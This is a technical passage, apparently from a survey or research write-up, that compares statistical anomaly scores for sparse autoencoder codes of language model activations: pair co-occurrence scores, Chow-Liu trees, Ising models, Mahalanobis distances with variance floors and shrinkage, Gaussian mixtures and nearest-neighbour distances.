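Token C's unusual pair contributes 4.6 nats if both latents have a firing rate of 0.01, but the score also contains 2,015 other terms. If these vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats on ordinary tokens, their sum has a standard deviation of about 22 nats, which makes C undetectable. The sum probably varies even more than that, because each latent appears in 63 of the pairs. Using the largest term, or the average of the largest few, as the score would make C stand out better.

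The sum also counts the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose ten latents always fire together, on one token in 1,000. Their joint firing is a single event with a surprisal of 6.9 nats. Treating them as independent gives ten times as much, 69 nats, so the correction for dependence should be −62 nats. But ten latents form 45 pairs, each with a PMI of 6.9 nats, so the pair score subtracts 311 nats. The total is then −242 nats, which would correspond to a probability far above 1. The pair score is therefore not a log probability, and a token with many tightly linked latents can have a total so low that nothing else unusual about the token could make it score as anomalous.

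### Chow-Liu trees

A Chow-Liu tree avoids the double counting by using only some of the pairs. It connects all latents without forming a loop, so every latent except one, the root $r$, has a single parent $\pi(j)$. If $a_j$ is 1 when latent $j$ is active and 0 when it is silent, the probability of a whole pattern is

$$P(a) = P(a_r)\prod_{j \neq r} P\bigl(a_j \mid a_{\pi(j)}\bigr).$$

The surprisal under this model is the independent surprisal minus a PMI term for each link in the tree, where each term now depends on whether the two linked latents are on or off. For the ten latents that always fire together, the tree's nine links subtract 62 nats and leave the correct 6.9. A tree would also score the ultra-rare cluster in Nanda's autoencoder much better than a sum of surprisals would, because once one member has fired, most of the others add little surprisal.

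To choose the links, the algorithm computes the mutual information of every pair, which is the average PMI over the four combinations of on and off:

$$I(i;j) = \sum_{a,b \in \{0,1\}} p_{ij}(a,b) \ln \frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

It then adds pairs in order from the highest value to the lowest, skipping any that would close a loop. Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025) explain in *Minimax entropy* why mutual information is the right quantity. Adding one pair's measured correlation to an independent model reduces the model's uncertainty by exactly that pair's mutual information. In a tree these reductions add up, so the best tree has the largest total mutual information.

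Researchers already use such trees to detect anomalies in other kinds of data. *Learning to Pay Attention* (2026) fits one to survey answers and ranks respondents by the log-likelihood of their answers. Attentive people tend to answer related questions consistently, so a low likelihood suggests that someone answered carelessly.

Recordings of neurons are a closer analogue, since neurons are also numerous and mostly silent. *Exactly solvable statistical physics models for large neuronal populations* (2023) finds the best tree in time that grows with the square of the number of neurons. The tree correctly predicts that about 50 or more neurons fire together roughly 100 times as often as they would if independent. In *Exact minimax entropy models of large-scale neuronal activity* (2024), the best tree for cells in the mouse hippocampus uses 0.1% of all pairwise correlations but captures 50 times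 as much information as a random tree. Latents may not be so strongly correlated.

A tree can detect when a latent is silent even though its usual partner fires, which the pair score can't. If a latent fires on 95% of the tokens where its parent fires, its silence when the parent fires has a surprisal of 3 nats. The independent model would assign that silence almost no surprisal.

The tree is badly suited to token C. It has 16,383 links, one for every 8,192 possible pairs, and these go to pairs with high mutual information. Two latents with firing rates of 0.01 have a mutual information of 0.056 nats if they always fire together, but only 0.0001 nats if they never do, because latents this rare would seldom fire together even if they were independent. Even a pair that fires together four times as often as chance has more than twice as much mutual information as a pair that never does. The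 tree would therefore almost always leave out the exclusion that makes C unusual. It would probably include the dense opposite latents, since two latents that each fire on 40% of tokens and never together have a mutual information of 0.29 nats.

### The Ising model

The pairwise Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets, can include every pair. It writes the state of each latent as $s_i = 1$ if active and $s_i = -1$ if silent:

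$$P(s) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Bigl(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij} s_i s_j\Bigr).$$

The field $h_i$ mainly accounts for how often latent $i$ fires. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents $i$ and $j$ tend to be in the same state given the rest of the code, and negative if they tend to be in opposite states. This distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match the firing rates and joint firing rates in the trusted data, so it adds no other structure.

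The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is a sum over every possible on-off pattern, about $10^{4932}$ of them for 16,384 latents. Scoring doesn't require computing $Z$, because it is the same for every token. After rewriting the model in terms of 0 and 1, one can rank tokens by adding one term for each of the 64 active latents and one for each of their 2,016 pairs, which takes as little computation as the pair score. Fitting the couplings is harder, because changing any of them changes $Z$. Carcamo and colleagues note that fitting often requires computationally intensive simulations.

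Pseudolikelihood avoids computing $Z$. It replaces the probability of the whole pattern with a product of simpler ones, each giving the state of one latent when all the others are known:

$$P(s_i = 1 \mid \text{all other latents}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-2\,(h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij} s_j)\bigr)}.$$

Each of these is a logistic regression that predicts one latent from the other 16,383. Together they have 134 million couplings to estimate from a million tokens, so the fit needs a penalty that keeps most couplings small or at zero. Simpler methods may work as well. *High-dimensional structure learning of binary pairwise Markov networks* (2019) reports that simple pairwise tests can identify which pairs interact more accurately than pseudolikelihood in common high-dimensional settings.

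A top-k rule fixes the number of active latents, so the regressions can predict each latent perfectly by counting how many others are active. If k is 64, a latent must be active when 63 of the others are and inactive when 64 are. The regressions can therefore use the same negative coupling for every pair and learn nothing about which latents tend to be active together. A penalty on large couplings limits this problem, and autoencoders that let the number of active latents vary mostly avoid it.

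Unlike PMI, couplings separate direct from indirect dependence. Suppose a latent for legal text fires on 1% of tokens. Latents for courts and contracts each fire independently on half of those tokens, and almost never elsewhere. Their PMI is 4.6 nats, although legal text is the only thing that connects them. Their coupling is about zero, because once the legal latent is known, neither helps to predict the other. If both fire on a token without the legal latent, the pair score makes the token look normal, since the two often fire together. The Ising model scores it as unusual, since each almost never fires without the legal latent.

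### What triples would require

Each pair among three latents may fire together even though all three never do. Pair scores and trees cannot represent this pattern directly. The Ising model also has no term for it, though its couplings imply a probability for every triple.

There are 733 billion possible triples, and each token contains 41,664 of them. In a million tokens, the average triple fires 0.057 times. It would take 264 million tokens for it to fire 15 times, as the average pair does in one million. The detector could store a list of the tokens on which each latent fired and compare three lists when needed, so storage isn't an obstacle. But most zero counts would be uninformative. For a zero count in a million tokens to be significant at the 5% level, even when testing only one triple, each latent has to fire on about 1.4% of tokens, more than three times the mean rate.

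One could instead fit a model of pairs and look for triples that it predicts badly. *Statistical physics of large-scale neural activity with loops* (2024) fits models that are richer than trees but can still be solved exactly, and finds that they predict correlations they were not fitted to, among both pairs and triplets of neurons. If the same holds for latents, most triples would add little to a good model of pairs.

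### Latents that share a concept

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) fits Ising models to sparse codes to find groups of latents that jointly represent a continuous concept, such as temperature or the day of the week. It does not use them to detect anomalies. In a language model's activations, the values of such a concept often form a curve or surface (a manifold). Days of the week, for example, lie on a circle. Each latent has only one direction, so representing a circle takes several latents.

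They describe three ways in which latents can do this, each with its own pattern of couplings:

| Regime | How the latents represent the concept | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | A small, fixed group fires for every value | Mostly positive |
| Tiling in its pure form ("shattering") | Each latent fires for its own range of values | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Many redundant latents fire in overlapping subgroups | Positive and negative |

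The first test used synthetic data where the correct groups were known. Each data point mixed four of 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, tori and helices, placed in a 128-dimensional space. The top-k autoencoders trained on this data had 512 latents, with between 3 and 25 active. Capture was measured by how well a few latents could reconstruct each shape, using about as many latents as the shape has dimensions in that space. Capture was best at about 4 active latents. With many more, the autoencoders moved into dilution.

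Bhalla and colleagues could recover the groups from the couplings even outside the capture regime. They recorded only whether each latent was on or off, fitted the model by penalized pseudolikelihood, and split the latents into communities linked by strong couplings, positive or negative. The groups were clearest with about 8 to 16 active latents, somewhat more than was best for capture. That range makes sense because most of the shapes occupy two to four dimensions, so a mixture of four shapes needs about ten latents.

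Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens, and studied nine concepts. None of the autoencoders achieved compact capture. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a concept well after they outnumbered the dimensions it occupied, so they place current autoencoders in the dilution regime. When the concept was calendar years, most autoencoders had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

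They also compared five ways to measure how closely two latents are related, using three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and conditional co-activation (how often one latent fires when the other does) separated the three concepts most clearly. PMI, the fifth measure, did less well than these two, while the similarity of the latents' directions and the correlation of their activation strengths both failed. The comparison used only nine latents, so it is weak evidence about a whole dictionary.

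Finally, they applied the procedure without labels to a BatchTopK autoencoder with 32,768 latents and an average of 64 active. The procedure recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one they had not looked for, representing measurement error and imprecision in scientific texts. They still regard the method as an unreliable workaround, because latents that respond to several concepts make the couplings less clear.

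### What a forbidden pair can mean

These results make token C harder to interpret. Latents that represent different values of one concept rarely fire together, so two latents that strongly exclude each other may just be two such values. If seven latents represent the days of the week, they form 21 pairs that rarely or never fire together. A phrase such as "late on Tuesday or early on Wednesday" might activate two of these latents at once. Its pair score would then be highly anomalous, although the input is merely ambiguous and the model may process it in the usual way.

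A detector could try to separate the two cases by grouping the latents first. A forbidden pair within one group would suggest an ambiguous value, while a pair from two unrelated groups would be better evidence of something new. Nobody appears to have tested this, and it depends on groups that are hard to recover under dilution. Grouping latents by direction alone isn't enough either. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) separates three properties of a pair: how much the directions overlap, how often the latents fire together, and how strongly they fire when they do. The directions of two latents may overlap a good deal even if the latents never fire on the same input.

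Some pairs of latents can never fire together. If two latents have exactly opposite encoder directions, their pre-activations always add up to the sum of their biases, so both can fire only if that sum is positive. The dense pairs are only nearly opposite, so both latents in a pair may be able to fire, but it would take an unusual activation. If this can almost never happen, the 12 nats it would add are of little use.

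An anomaly that combines two familiar concepts may not activate both of the expected latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compares the latents active for two synthetic features separately with those active for their combination. The combination activated few unexpected latents, but some of the expected ones did not fire, possibly because their values fell below the firing threshold. The effect was mild, but if one of the two latents in C's pair did not fire, there would be no pair to score, and the anomaly would look more like token E.

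### Co-occurrence graphs and changed correlations

Several researchers mapping what a model has learned have already collected the statistics such a detector needs. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) counted how often latents appear in the same sentences of a biology textbook, after removing those that respond to punctuation or other generic patterns. They weighted each link between two latents by the Jaccard index, the number of sentences that contain both divided by the number that contain at least one. The resulting graph recovers much of the book's division into chapters. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) instead uses mutual information, scaled by how variable the two latents are. It keeps the top 1% of pairs and finds 814 clusters.

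These graphs are of limited use for detecting C because they are built to show which latents occur together. A Jaccard index of zero could mean that two common latents exclude each other or that two rare ones have not yet occurred together, and the graph drops both pairs. Two latents that never fire on the same token may often fire in the same sentence, so counting co-occurrences by sentence would suit anomalies that mix topics, but detecting exclusions like C's requires counting by token.

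In an online discussion of autoencoders for anomaly detection, one participant suggested that correlations between latents might differ on anomalous data even if the autoencoder was trained only on normal data. Looking for these differences might work better than looking for changed correlations in the raw activations. An extreme version would look for unusual circuits, meaning chains of latents that influence one another. Another participant found the idea plausible but wondered whether it would work against an adversary.

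A correlation is a property of many tokens, so this idea is easier to test on a batch than on a single input. An average pair fires together 15 times per million trusted tokens, so it should fire together about 1.5 times in 100,000 untrusted tokens. If it fires together 15 times instead, the probability of that happening by chance is about $10^{-10}$, small enough to be convincing even after checking all 134 million pairs. However, a single repetitive document could produce the same count, so the joint firings should come from several documents. A batch test also works only for offline detection.

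No published study appears to have tested a co-occurrence likelihood as an anomaly score on a language model. Johnston and colleagues come closest, but neither of the two scores they designed specifically for sparse codes uses pairs of latents. One counts unseen latents, and the other is a Mahalanobis distance that treats latents as independent. The case for pair scores on language models therefore rests on the derivations above and on results from other kinds of data.

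## Gaussian distances on sparse codes

The rarity and co-occurrence scores cannot detect token D, in which one latent fires at three times its usual strength. The Mahalanobis distance uses the activation values, measuring how far a code is from the mean of the trusted codes, scaled by how much those codes vary. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018) applied it to ordinary autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers, and found that it often helped to detect unfamiliar images. A sparse code is longer than the activation it describes and is mostly zeros, so the distance behaves differently on sparse codes.

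### Two versions of the distance

Let $\mu$ be the mean of the trusted codes and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. The full squared distance is

$$D^2_{\text{full}}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

The diagonal version ignores covariances and uses only each latent's variance $\sigma_j^2$:

$$D^2_{\text{diag}}(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{(z_j-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

Each term in the squared diagonal distance is the squared number of standard deviations between a latent's activation and its mean. The diagonal version treats the latents as uncorrelated, while the full one allows for linear correlations. Ranking tokens by either distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the corresponding Gaussian fit, since a Gaussian's negative log density is half the squared distance plus a constant.

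If the codes in the running example were Gaussian, the squared distance of normal tokens would average 16,384, the number of latents, with a standard deviation of 181. The average is the same for any distribution in which every latent varies, but the standard deviation can differ. One can still compute the distance for non-Gaussian data, but *Use of Historical Individual Patient Data in Analysis of Clinical Trials* (2020) warns that it becomes a less appropriate measure of membership as the data depart from an elliptical shape. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (2010), a review of ways to pair similar subjects, reports that the distance can work quite well with fewer than eight variables, but less well with many variables or non-normal ones.

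A Gaussian fits sparse codes poorly. A latent that fires at the mean rate, one token in 256, and always with strength 1 has a mean activation of 0.0039 and a standard deviation of 0.062, so whenever it fires it is 16 standard deviations above its mean. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation would give a value at least that high a probability of about $10^{-57}$. It would also put 47% of its probability on negative activations, which the code cannot contain.

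### How rarity enters the diagonal distance

An on-off latent with firing rate $p$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. Its term in the diagonal distance is therefore

$$\text{firing: } \frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p}, \qquad \text{silent: } \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The first expression is the odds against firing. The Bernoulli model adds up the logarithms of these odds, whereas the diagonal distance adds up the odds themselves. For the token with five active latents used earlier, this makes a large difference:

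| Firing rate | Added to the squared distance by firing | Added by silence | Surprisal of firing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.053 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| Total if all five fire | 11,120 | | 25.3 |

The rarest latent accounts for 90% of the squared distance but only 36% of the surprisal. In practice, the diagonal distance is close to a score based on the rarest active latent alone.

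Averaged over the trusted tokens, every on-off latent adds exactly 1 to the squared distance, however rare it is. A rare latent adds almost nothing on most tokens and a huge amount on the few where it fires, whereas a common latent adds only small amounts. The scores of ordinary tokens therefore vary widely. Suppose 1,000 latents each fire on one token in 10,000. About 10% of ordinary tokens activate at least one of them, and each active latent adds nearly 10,000 to a score that averages 16,384. If the threshold flags 5% of ordinary tokens, a token that activates one such latent might not be flagged.

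Random variation in the counts also affects the squared distance more than it affects surprisal. A latent seen once in a million trusted tokens adds 999,999 to the squared distance when it fires again, and one seen twice adds about half as much, although their surprisals differ by only 0.7 nats.

Statisticians who match patients with similar controls have the same problem. Rosenbaum, in *Robust Mahalanobis Distance Matrix for Optimal Matching*, gives the example of matching people by US state. The Mahalanobis distance penalizes a mismatch on Wyoming much more than one on California because fewer people live in Wyoming. According to *Outcome Based Matching* (2017), an event rarely recorded in health records, such as a history of falling, in effect forces an exact match.

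Rosenbaum's remedy is to replace each variable's values with their ranks and then give all variables the same variance. *MultiObjMatch* (2024), a software package for matching, uses this version by default. It would not suit anomaly detection on sparse codes, because an on-off latent that fires would add $3(1-p)^2$ to the score, which is about 3 for any rare latent. With 64 active latents, nearly every token would get a similar score. The remedy stops rare latents from dominating by discarding how rare they are, which is the information used to detect anomalies. Surprisal is a compromise because it grows with rarity, but only logarithmically.

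### Strengths, absences and unseen latents

Real latents fire with varying strength. Suppose a latent fires with probability $p$, and that its strength when it fires has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Over all tokens, its mean is $pm$ and its variance is $ps^2 + p(1-p)m^2$. Firing with strength $a$ then adds

$$\frac{(a-pm)^2}{ps^2+p(1-p)m^2} \;\approx\; \frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{(a/m)^2}{1+(s/m)^2} \quad \text{for small } p.$$

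The strength is squared, so tripling it has about the same effect as making the latent nine times rarer. Token D's latent fires at three times its usual strength. If it fires at the mean rate and $s$ is half of $m$, it adds 1,844, compared with 204 at its usual strength. This increase of 1,640 is easy to miss when a rare latent on an ordinary token can add 10,000. If the latent fires on half of all tokens, tripling its strength raises its contribution by only 16.

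A better model, which statisticians call a hurdle model, would give each latent a probability of firing and a separate distribution of strengths when it fires. D's latent is four standard deviations above its usual strength, which would add 8 nats regardless of its firing rate. That would still be hard to notice in a sum over 64 latents, but an analyst could report the most unusual strength as a separate score.

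Token E lacks a latent that fires on 99% of trusted tokens. If that latent were simply on or off, its silence would add 99, less than the 255 that any latent with the mean firing rate adds by firing. Variable strength makes the absence even harder to detect. Silence then adds

$$\frac{p}{(s/m)^2 + 1 - p},$$

which is only 3.8 if $s$ is half of $m$. Most of a dense latent's variance comes from changes in strength, and zero is just two standard deviations below its usual strength. The diagonal distance can detect E only if the missing latent normally fires with nearly constant strength and few rare latents are active.

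The distance is undefined for token B. Its new latent never fired on the trusted data, so the latent's variance is zero and the formula divides by zero. The detector could drop all latents with zero variance, but then it would miss B.

Robust statistics do not help with sparse codes. *A Latent Space Correlation-Aware Autoencoder for Anomaly Detection in Skewed Data* (Roy, Singhal and colleagues, 2023) replaced the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median. Its autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.96 on the anomalies closest to normal data in a network traffic dataset, compared with 0.63 for one that used the mean and covariance. But its codes were short and dense. In a sparse code, nearly every latent is zero on more than half of tokens, so its median and median absolute deviation are both zero and the robust distance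 would be undefined.

### Variance floors

The simplest way to avoid dividing by zero is to add a small constant $\epsilon$, called a variance floor, to every variance. The effect on on-off latents is as follows:

| Firing rate | Added by firing, no floor | Floor of 0.0001 | Floor of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0039 (the mean) | 255 | 249 | 203 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 4,999 | 909 |
| 0.000001 | 999,999 | 9,901 | 999 |
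| Never seen | undefined | 10,000 | 1,000 |

With a floor of $\epsilon$, a latent of strength 1 can add at most about $1/\epsilon$ to the score. Latents with firing rates well below $\epsilon$ all add nearly the same amount, whether they have never been seen or fire once in a million tokens. The floor determines how anomalous B appears, and the trusted data give little basis for choosing it.

The right floor also depends on the scale of the activations. If latents typically fire with strength 10 instead of 1, their variances are 100 times larger, and the same floor has much less effect. Setting each latent's floor to a fraction of its squared typical strength would solve this for latents that have fired. For an unseen latent, the analyst would have to take the typical strength from the autoencoder's training data.

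### The full covariance matrix

With 16,384 latents, the covariance matrix has about 134 million distinct entries, more than twice the number of non-zero activations in a million trusted tokens. Storing them at four bytes each takes about 540 megabytes, which is manageable. A dictionary of a million latents would need 500 billion entries.

The covariance matrix is often singular, meaning it has no inverse. A latent that never activates on the trusted data gives it a row and a column of zeros. The matrix is also singular whenever there are fewer trusted examples than latents, which is likely if the detector stores only one code per prompt. The entries of an on-off code from a top-k autoencoder always add up to 64, so their total never varies and the matrix is singular no matter how much data the detector has.

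Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, explain that even when a sample covariance matrix is invertible, inverting it greatly amplifies estimation error unless there are many more observations than dimensions. The running example has 61 tokens per latent, but these may include too few independent observations if they come from only 1,000 documents, since there would then be 16 latents for every document.

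A common workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which ignores every direction with zero variance. Unseen latents then add nothing to the distance, so the detector misses B. A second problem arises when there are fewer trusted examples than latents and no example is redundant. Every trusted example is then exactly the same distance from the mean, because the fitted Gaussian can adapt to each one. These distances can't be used to set a threshold, so the detector needs separate trusted data for that.

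When the covariance matrix can be estimated well, the full distance uses its correlations to correct some of the double counting. In the earlier example, ten latents always fire together, on one token in 1,000. Their joint firing adds 9,990 to the diagonal distance but only 999 to the full distance computed with a pseudo-inverse, as if they were one latent. The full distance also increases more when a latent fires without another that usually fires with it. If two latents each fire on 1% of tokens, and each fires on 95% of the tokens where the other does, one firing alone adds 1,025 to the full distance, compared with 99 to the diagonal distance.

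Token C's two latents each fire on 1% of tokens and never together, which gives them a correlation of only −0.01. If both fire, they add 200 to the full distance and 198 to the diagonal one. The covariance matrix includes the exclusion between them, but the exclusion hardly affects the distance because the latents are so rare. If two latents that each fire on 40% of tokens and never together both fired, they would add 9 to the full distance and 3 to the diagonal one, but even 9 is negligible beside what a single rare latent adds.

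### Shrinkage and projection

The largest sample eigenvalues, which are the variances along the matrix's main directions, tend to be too large, and the smallest too small. Since the distance divides by them, underestimated variances do the most damage. Ledoit and Wolf correct for this by shrinking the sample covariance matrix $S$ towards a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma^* = w\,\bar v\, I + (1-w)\,S, \qquad w = \frac{b^2}{a^2+b^2}.$$

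Here $\bar v$ is the average variance, $b^2$ is the expected squared error of $S$, and $a^2$ measures how far the true covariance matrix is from $\bar v I$. The identity receives more weight when $S$ is less accurate. Ledoit and Wolf estimate $w$ from the data without assuming a Gaussian, but they assume independent observations. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the formula would probably underestimate the error and shrink too little.

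For rare latents, shrinkage acts like a minimum variance of $w\bar v$. Suppose $w$ is 0.1 and the average variance $\bar v$ is 0.0039. Ignoring correlations, an unseen latent of strength 1 would add 2,570 to the squared distance, and one with a firing rate of 0.0001 would add 2,087, compared with 9,999 without shrinkage. But a few strong latents could raise the average variance so much that rare latents have little effect. A single latent with a variance of 1,000 raises it by 0.06, about 16 times the variance of an on-off latent with the mean firing rate. Scaling each latent to unit variance before shrinkage prevents this, but the latent with a firing rate of 0.0001 then adds 9,999 again.

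Ledoit and Wolf also warn against assuming a diagonal matrix, because the estimate may then be very different from the true covariance. A drawback of their formula is that it minimises the error in the covariance matrix, whereas the distance uses the inverse. Ledoit and Wolf (2022), in *Quadratic shrinkage for large covariance matrices*, later proposed an estimator that shrinks the inverse eigenvalues instead. Another option is to estimate an inverse matrix in which most entries are zero. According to *Covariance estimation*, in the documentation of the Python library scikit-learn, this tends to work better than shrinkage when there are about as many samples as features, or fewer samples, but it can be unstable for very correlated data.

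Projection reduces the number of dimensions before the distance is measured. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions with the most variance, which in a sparse code are mostly those of frequent or strong latents. A latent that fires on one token in 10,000 contributes so little variance that PCA would usually discard it, unless it correlates with something more common. Projection therefore stops rare latents from dominating the score, but it may also discard the latents that reveal an anomaly.

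Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, use an SAE to choose the directions. They work with image classifiers and a top-k autoencoder with 32 of 6,144 latents active. Two images of the same class share only about five active latents, and they conclude from this that raw codes have no well-defined distribution for each class. That seems too strong, since a distribution can exist even if its samples overlap little. The practical problem is that they use at most 300 images per class, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 6,144 latents.

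To solve this, they select the 16 latents that are most active on average for each class. They project the classifier's activation, not the code, onto the space spanned by those latents' decoder directions, and measure a Mahalanobis distance there with a variance floor of 0.001. They then add this distance to the score of an existing detector. The table uses a Mahalanobis-type detector as the existing one and shows the AUROC on images that resemble the training classes but belong to none of them.

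| Added to the existing detector | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.799 | 0.747 |
| Distance in 16 random dimensions | 0.796 | 0.745 |
| Distance in all dimensions, with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage | 0.805 | 0.756 |
| Distance in 16 dimensions chosen with PCA for each class | 0.816 | 0.767 |
| Distance in 16 dimensions chosen with the SAE | 0.812 | 0.782 |

Choosing good directions clearly helped, but this did not require an SAE. The SAE and PCA versions had the same average AUROC over seven classifiers, 0.797. The SAE version was more consistent, since it fell at most 0.009 below the best choice of directions, compared with 0.019 for PCA. These results provide little evidence about rare latents, because the method uses only the most active ones.

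### Why a change of basis is not enough

The full distance does not depend on the coordinates used to describe the data. Suppose $y = Az + c$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. The mean becomes $A\mu + c$ and the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, so

$$(y-\mu_y)^\top \Sigma_y^{-1}(y-\mu_y) = (z-\mu)^\top A^\top (A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1} A\,(z-\mu) = (z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

*Mahalanobis Matching and Equal Percent Bias Reduction* describes this invariance as an advantage, since whether two patients match shouldn't depend on whether their temperatures are in Celsius or Fahrenheit. For sparse codes, it means that a linear, invertible change to more interpretable coordinates cannot improve the full distance. Distances on sparse codes can therefore differ from distances on raw activations only because of the encoder's non-linearity, its greater width or the diagonal approximation.

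Width does not help without the non-linearity. A linear encoder with 16,384 outputs would produce many redundant coordinates, and the distance computed with a pseudo-inverse would equal the distance on the original activation, provided the encoder loses no information. Variance floors and shrinkage also make the choice of coordinates matter, because adding the same constant to every variance changes the distance differently in different coordinates.

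The diagonal approximation could change the distance a lot. Suppose an activation has 2,048 dimensions, and the latents are on-off, uncorrelated and rebuild the activation exactly. If they all fire at about the mean rate and their directions have unit length and are evenly spread, the total variance is about 64, or 0.031 per dimension. A rare latent that fires with strength 1 moves the activation by one unit, which adds about $1/0.031 = 32$ to the full squared distance on raw activations. That distance averages 2,048, so the increase is small. The same latent adds 9,999 to the diagonal distance on the code if its firing rate is 0.0001. The raw distance is much less sensitive because many other latents also cause variation along that direction.

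The available test does not confirm this derived advantage. Johnston and colleagues found that the diagonal distance on SAE codes performed about as well as the full distance on raw activations. They also tried a normalising flow, an invertible, non-linear function trained to turn activations into a simpler distribution. The Mahalanobis distance gave nearly the same results before and after this transformation, which EleutherAI found somewhat surprising. The distance's invariance under invertible linear maps doesn't guarantee this for a non-linear function, but it would explain the result if the flow was close to linear on the test data.

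The raw distance can be a weak baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.894 for a Mahalanobis detector on one image classifier and 0.740 on another.

### Mixtures of Gaussians

A single Gaussian has one centre, but normal text covers many topics. A Gaussian mixture combines several Gaussians, each with its own mean, covariance matrix and share of the data. A code's anomaly score is its negative log density under the whole mixture. A token about law would be close to the component for legal text even if it is far from the overall mean.

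With full covariance matrices, ten components would have about 1.3 billion parameters, to be estimated from 64 million non-zero activations. Diagonal components have only about 33,000 parameters each, so a mixture of 100 would have 3.3 million. But adding components leaves less data for each one. If 100 components each receive 10,000 tokens, a latent with a firing rate of 0.0001 is expected to fire once per component, and by chance would be absent from 37% of them. Latents that respond to topics would be absent from even more. Their variance in those components would be zero, so the variance floor would determine how anomalous they appear. This could still be useful, since a familiar latent for legal text would count as unusual on a token whose other latents match recipes.

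A mixture also doesn't easily handle latents that are usually zero. Two components could model a single latent, a narrow one at zero and a wider one for its strength when it fires. But with 16,384 independent latents, a mixture over whole codes would need a component for every combination of on and off. The hurdle model avoids this by giving each latent its own on and off states.

Johnston and colleagues tested a mixture of two Gaussians on raw activations from the language model Mistral 7B. They fitted one Gaussian to the trusted data and one to the unlabelled test data, then repeatedly reassigned the test examples and refitted both. The mixture's average AUROC was 0.778, compared with 0.816 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, even though the mixture also used the test data. The comparison is rough because the mixture results leave out at least one task. Fitting the mixture to SAE codes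 would involve several times as many dimensions.

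## Distances to stored examples and class averages

Nearest-neighbour scoring stores the trusted codes instead of fitting a distribution to them, so it avoids the trouble that Gaussian mixtures have with sparse codes. The detector measures the distance from a new code to every stored one and uses the $m$-th smallest distance as the score.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied this score to the raw activations of image classifiers. They had found that the activations of each class don't follow a Gaussian. Their main test used a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Nearest-neighbour scoring had an average FPR95 of 54.7%, compared with 87.4% for the Mahalanobis distance. They used the 1,000th neighbour, whereas with $m = 1$ a single odd example in the trusted data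 would make everything near it look normal.

### Euclidean, cosine or Jaccard

Sparse codes allow a third distance besides the Euclidean and cosine ones. The Jaccard index of two active sets is the number of latents they share divided by the number that are active in either. Suppose two on-off codes have $a$ and $b$ active latents, of which they share $s$:

| Measure | In general | With 64 active in each |
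|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean distance | $a + b - 2s$ | $128 - 2s$ |
| Cosine similarity | $s/\sqrt{ab}$ | $s/64$ |
| Jaccard index | $s/(a+b-s)$ | $s/(128-s)$ |

In the running example, all three depend only on $s$, so they rank neighbours identically. Their rankings can differ when the number of active latents varies. Suppose a stored code has 64 active latents. A code with 20 active latents, 10 of them shared with the stored code, and a code with 100, 50 of them shared, are both at a squared Euclidean distance of 64 from it, but their cosine similarities to it are 0.28 and 0.63. A code with no active latents would also be at a squared distance of 64 from any stored code with 64 active latents, which is half the squared distance between two such codes that share none. With a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder, Euclidean distance could therefore make a token look normal just because few latents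 fired on it.

Raw activations have a similar problem, because unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter vectors than familiar ones. Sun, Ming and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, which lowered the FPR95 by 61 percentage points. Cosine similarity already includes this scaling.

The measures also differ when latents vary in strength. Suppose token D has the same active set as its nearest neighbour, but one latent fires at strength 3 instead of 1. This difference adds 4 to the squared Euclidean distance, as much as replacing two latents would, and lowers the cosine similarity from 1 to 0.97, but doesn't affect the Jaccard index.

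Whether such a difference is noticeable depends on how much ordinary tokens differ from their neighbours. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured the overlap of active sets at the last token of 300 sentences. The model was Gemma 3 27B, with dictionaries of 16,384 latents of which roughly 10 to 20 are active. Averaged over layers, the Jaccard index was as follows:

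| Pair of sentences | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| The same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic script | 0.73 |
| An English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
| The same sentence in Serbian and Russian | 0.50 |
| An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it | 0.39 |
| An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

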